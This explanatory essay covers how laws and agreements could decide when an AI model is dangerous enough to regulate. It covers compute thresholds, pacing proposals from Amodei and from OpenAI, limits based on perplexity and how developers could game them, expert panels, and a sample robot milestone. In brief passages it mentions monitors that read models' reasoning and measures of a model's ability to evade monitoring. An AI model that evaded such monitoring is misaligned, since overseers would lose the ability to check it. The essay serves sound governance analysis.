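Lawmakers have tried to avoid arguments about ability by counting the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission and assess the model's dangers, but can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes training done after the first stage.

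A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

A developer can work out the total computation before training starts, and rehearsing for a test doesn't change it. But computation is an input, so a trigger based on it is useful only while dangerous abilities require a lot of it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws largely assumed this just as developers were turning to other methods.

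In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes later training as well as the first stage. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Anthropic might therefore still fall under California's law because of its largest models, while smaller ones with advanced abilities stayed below its threshold.

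Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high to be the only trigger. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but outsiders can't check the comparison while developers keep their figures secret.

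A lower number would also go out of date. Suppose that each year, better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation they needed the year before. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and would soon fall below the European threshold as well. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, which would also bring in many harmless models.

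Computation still works reasonably well as a first screen. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to run tests and report the results, a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing and reporting. But being below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Two proposals for slowing down

AI executives have proposed commitments that would depend more directly on ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

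Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

| Part | Amodei's wait | Altman and Brockman's limits |
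|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | A model is about to pass an agreed limit |
| Measure | Not fixed in the outline | Perplexity suggested, first limit not set |
| Judge | Outside testers and the government | Not named |
| Consequence | A delay of about 60 to 90 days | No further progress until safeguards are adequate |
| Revision | Through new legislation | Limits change over time |

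Amodei's wait is easier to plan around because it ends on a known date, whether or not anyone has found out how to control the model. A developer could try to avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. If "much stronger" meant a gain of at least 10% on some scale, five steps of 9% would compound to a gain of about 54% (1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54) without triggering a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this.

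Altman and Brockman's limits would not expire, so they could hold back a model that nobody knows how to monitor. But a company that is losing money while it waits has a strong reason to judge its safeguards "adequate", which is the same reversed incentive that affects dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. The pause shows that it was willing to stop once, and the competitive harm explains why it wants its rivals to be under the same rule.

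### Perplexity and the case for it

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and calculate:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence these probabilities:

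| Token | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| −ln(probability) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The average in the bottom row is 0.69, so the perplexity is e^0.69, or about 2. The model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by this measure. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, a measure of prediction can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Such a measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

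OpenAI's figures give this some support. The company tests its models on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes a shared limit that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the software that reads a model's written reasoning.

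Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 is therefore precise, but it rests on a guess about which abilities appear at that level.

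### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's own capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures for OpenAI's models:

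| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that an index of this kind combines results from many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. The index shares their weaknesses, and in this case a competitor calculated it. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for small errors in the index to explain.

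Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number without changing the ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some actual tokens a probability of zero. A milder version would work too. Suppose a developer made a model give a probability of one in a million to one token in every 20, and left the rest at an average loss of 0.69:

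0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 13.8 = 1.35

This model would look worse than GPT-3.5. Larsen and his co-authors think that auditors would catch crude tricks, but that it may be unclear whether some unusual training methods count as cheating.

Even honest developers can get different numbers for the same ability. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln(probability) of 100, the loss per token is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 125 tokens and 0.63 for one that splits it into 160. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the results would still be hard to compare because each company tests on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

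The third objection is that developers would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further warning from Anthropic that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues worry that this unused progress would accumulate and let a company leap ahead once somebody relaxed or broke the limit.

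They still support a perplexity limit because they think an incomplete limit is better than none and developers could add others later. Kaplan would combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two positions overlap, since Pachocki also wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the problems. The main disagreement is whether to start now with one imperfect measure or wait for a better set.

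### Fixed tests and expert panels

A fixed test lets both parties know in advance what will count, but it can stop being useful. MMLU, a set of exam questions for AI models, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting the results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. If two companies had signed a contract in 2020 that took effect at 95%, no model could have triggered it fairly.

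Expert judgement can adapt to such surprises. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that turns the panel into a judge. It asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The AI must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

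1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is much more exact than OpenAI's charter. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the target does not move as people start to use AI in their own work. But the word "every" makes a false fail likely, because an AI that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it fell short in one obscure occupation. The definition is also hard to summarise. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sets a higher human standard but allows some exceptions.

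The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. The panelists answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's advances. The question measures when experts will believe that AGI exists, which could be before or after AGI is developed.

A majority vote helps if the experts' mistakes are independent. If each expert has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 about 95% of the time. But experts read the same reports and see the same demonstrations, so they can all be wrong together. A contract panel also faces pressure that a survey does not, because each party will want to choose the members. Neither party can be sure how the members will vote.

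Making a milestone more predictable therefore also makes it easier to game, because people can optimise for a number they know in advance. A judge who may ask for anything is hard to rehearse for, but also hard to plan around. An agreement or law can use both methods, with a simple count to decide when a proper examination is due and independent judges to run it with tasks nobody has seen.

### A weak trigger rewritten

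Suppose the milestone with the headline wording "1 million robots delivered" is meant to reward Tesla's chief executive for robots that do useful work in many places. A contest organiser might test that wording by looking for the simplest system that would pass. At least three kinds would: robots that stand idle, robots that people steer remotely, and robots that can do only one job. A stronger trigger would exclude all three.

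1. For 12 months in a row, at least 1 million Tesla robots each do at least 100 hours of paid work a month for customers that neither Tesla nor Musk controls.
2. People help the robots, on site or remotely, for no more than 2% of their working time.
3. A testing laboratory picks 30 of these robots at random and takes each to a workplace that is new to it. Each robot attempts ten jobs that the laboratory chose that morning. Together they complete at least 240 of the 300 jobs, and every attempt counts.
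4. The laboratory has no financial interest in Tesla, receives its fee before the test and publishes all the results.
5. Every two years, the laboratory reviews the jobs and the limits. Shareholders vote on any change to the limits, and no change affects a test that has already begun.

If the attempts are independent, robots that succeed 70% of the time would have about a 0.01% chance of completing 240 jobs, and robots that succeed 85% of the time would have a 99% chance. Robots that succeed 80% of the time would pass about half the time, so results for robots near that rate would depend largely on chance.

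Two years between reviews may suit factory-built robots but would be far too long for AI models. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The rewrite makes a company with competent robots more likely to fail the conditions. Suppose such a company has a 95% chance of meeting each of the first three conditions, and a company without competent robots has chances of 50%, 30% and 10%. If the conditions are independent, the first company meets all three 86% of the time and the second 1.5% of the time. Requiring all three conditions instead of only the first raises the likelihood ratio from 1.9 to 57, but it also raises the share of competent companies that fail from 5% to 14%.

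The conditions also have more ordinary drawbacks. Customers would have to share their work records and let strangers test robots on their premises. Musk would wait at least a year longer for his shares and could not be sure beforehand which jobs would count, so the award might motivate him less. Lawyers would argue about what counts as a "new" workplace. A robot that did one job very well for a million paying customers would fail the third condition, even though many shareholders would be happy with it.
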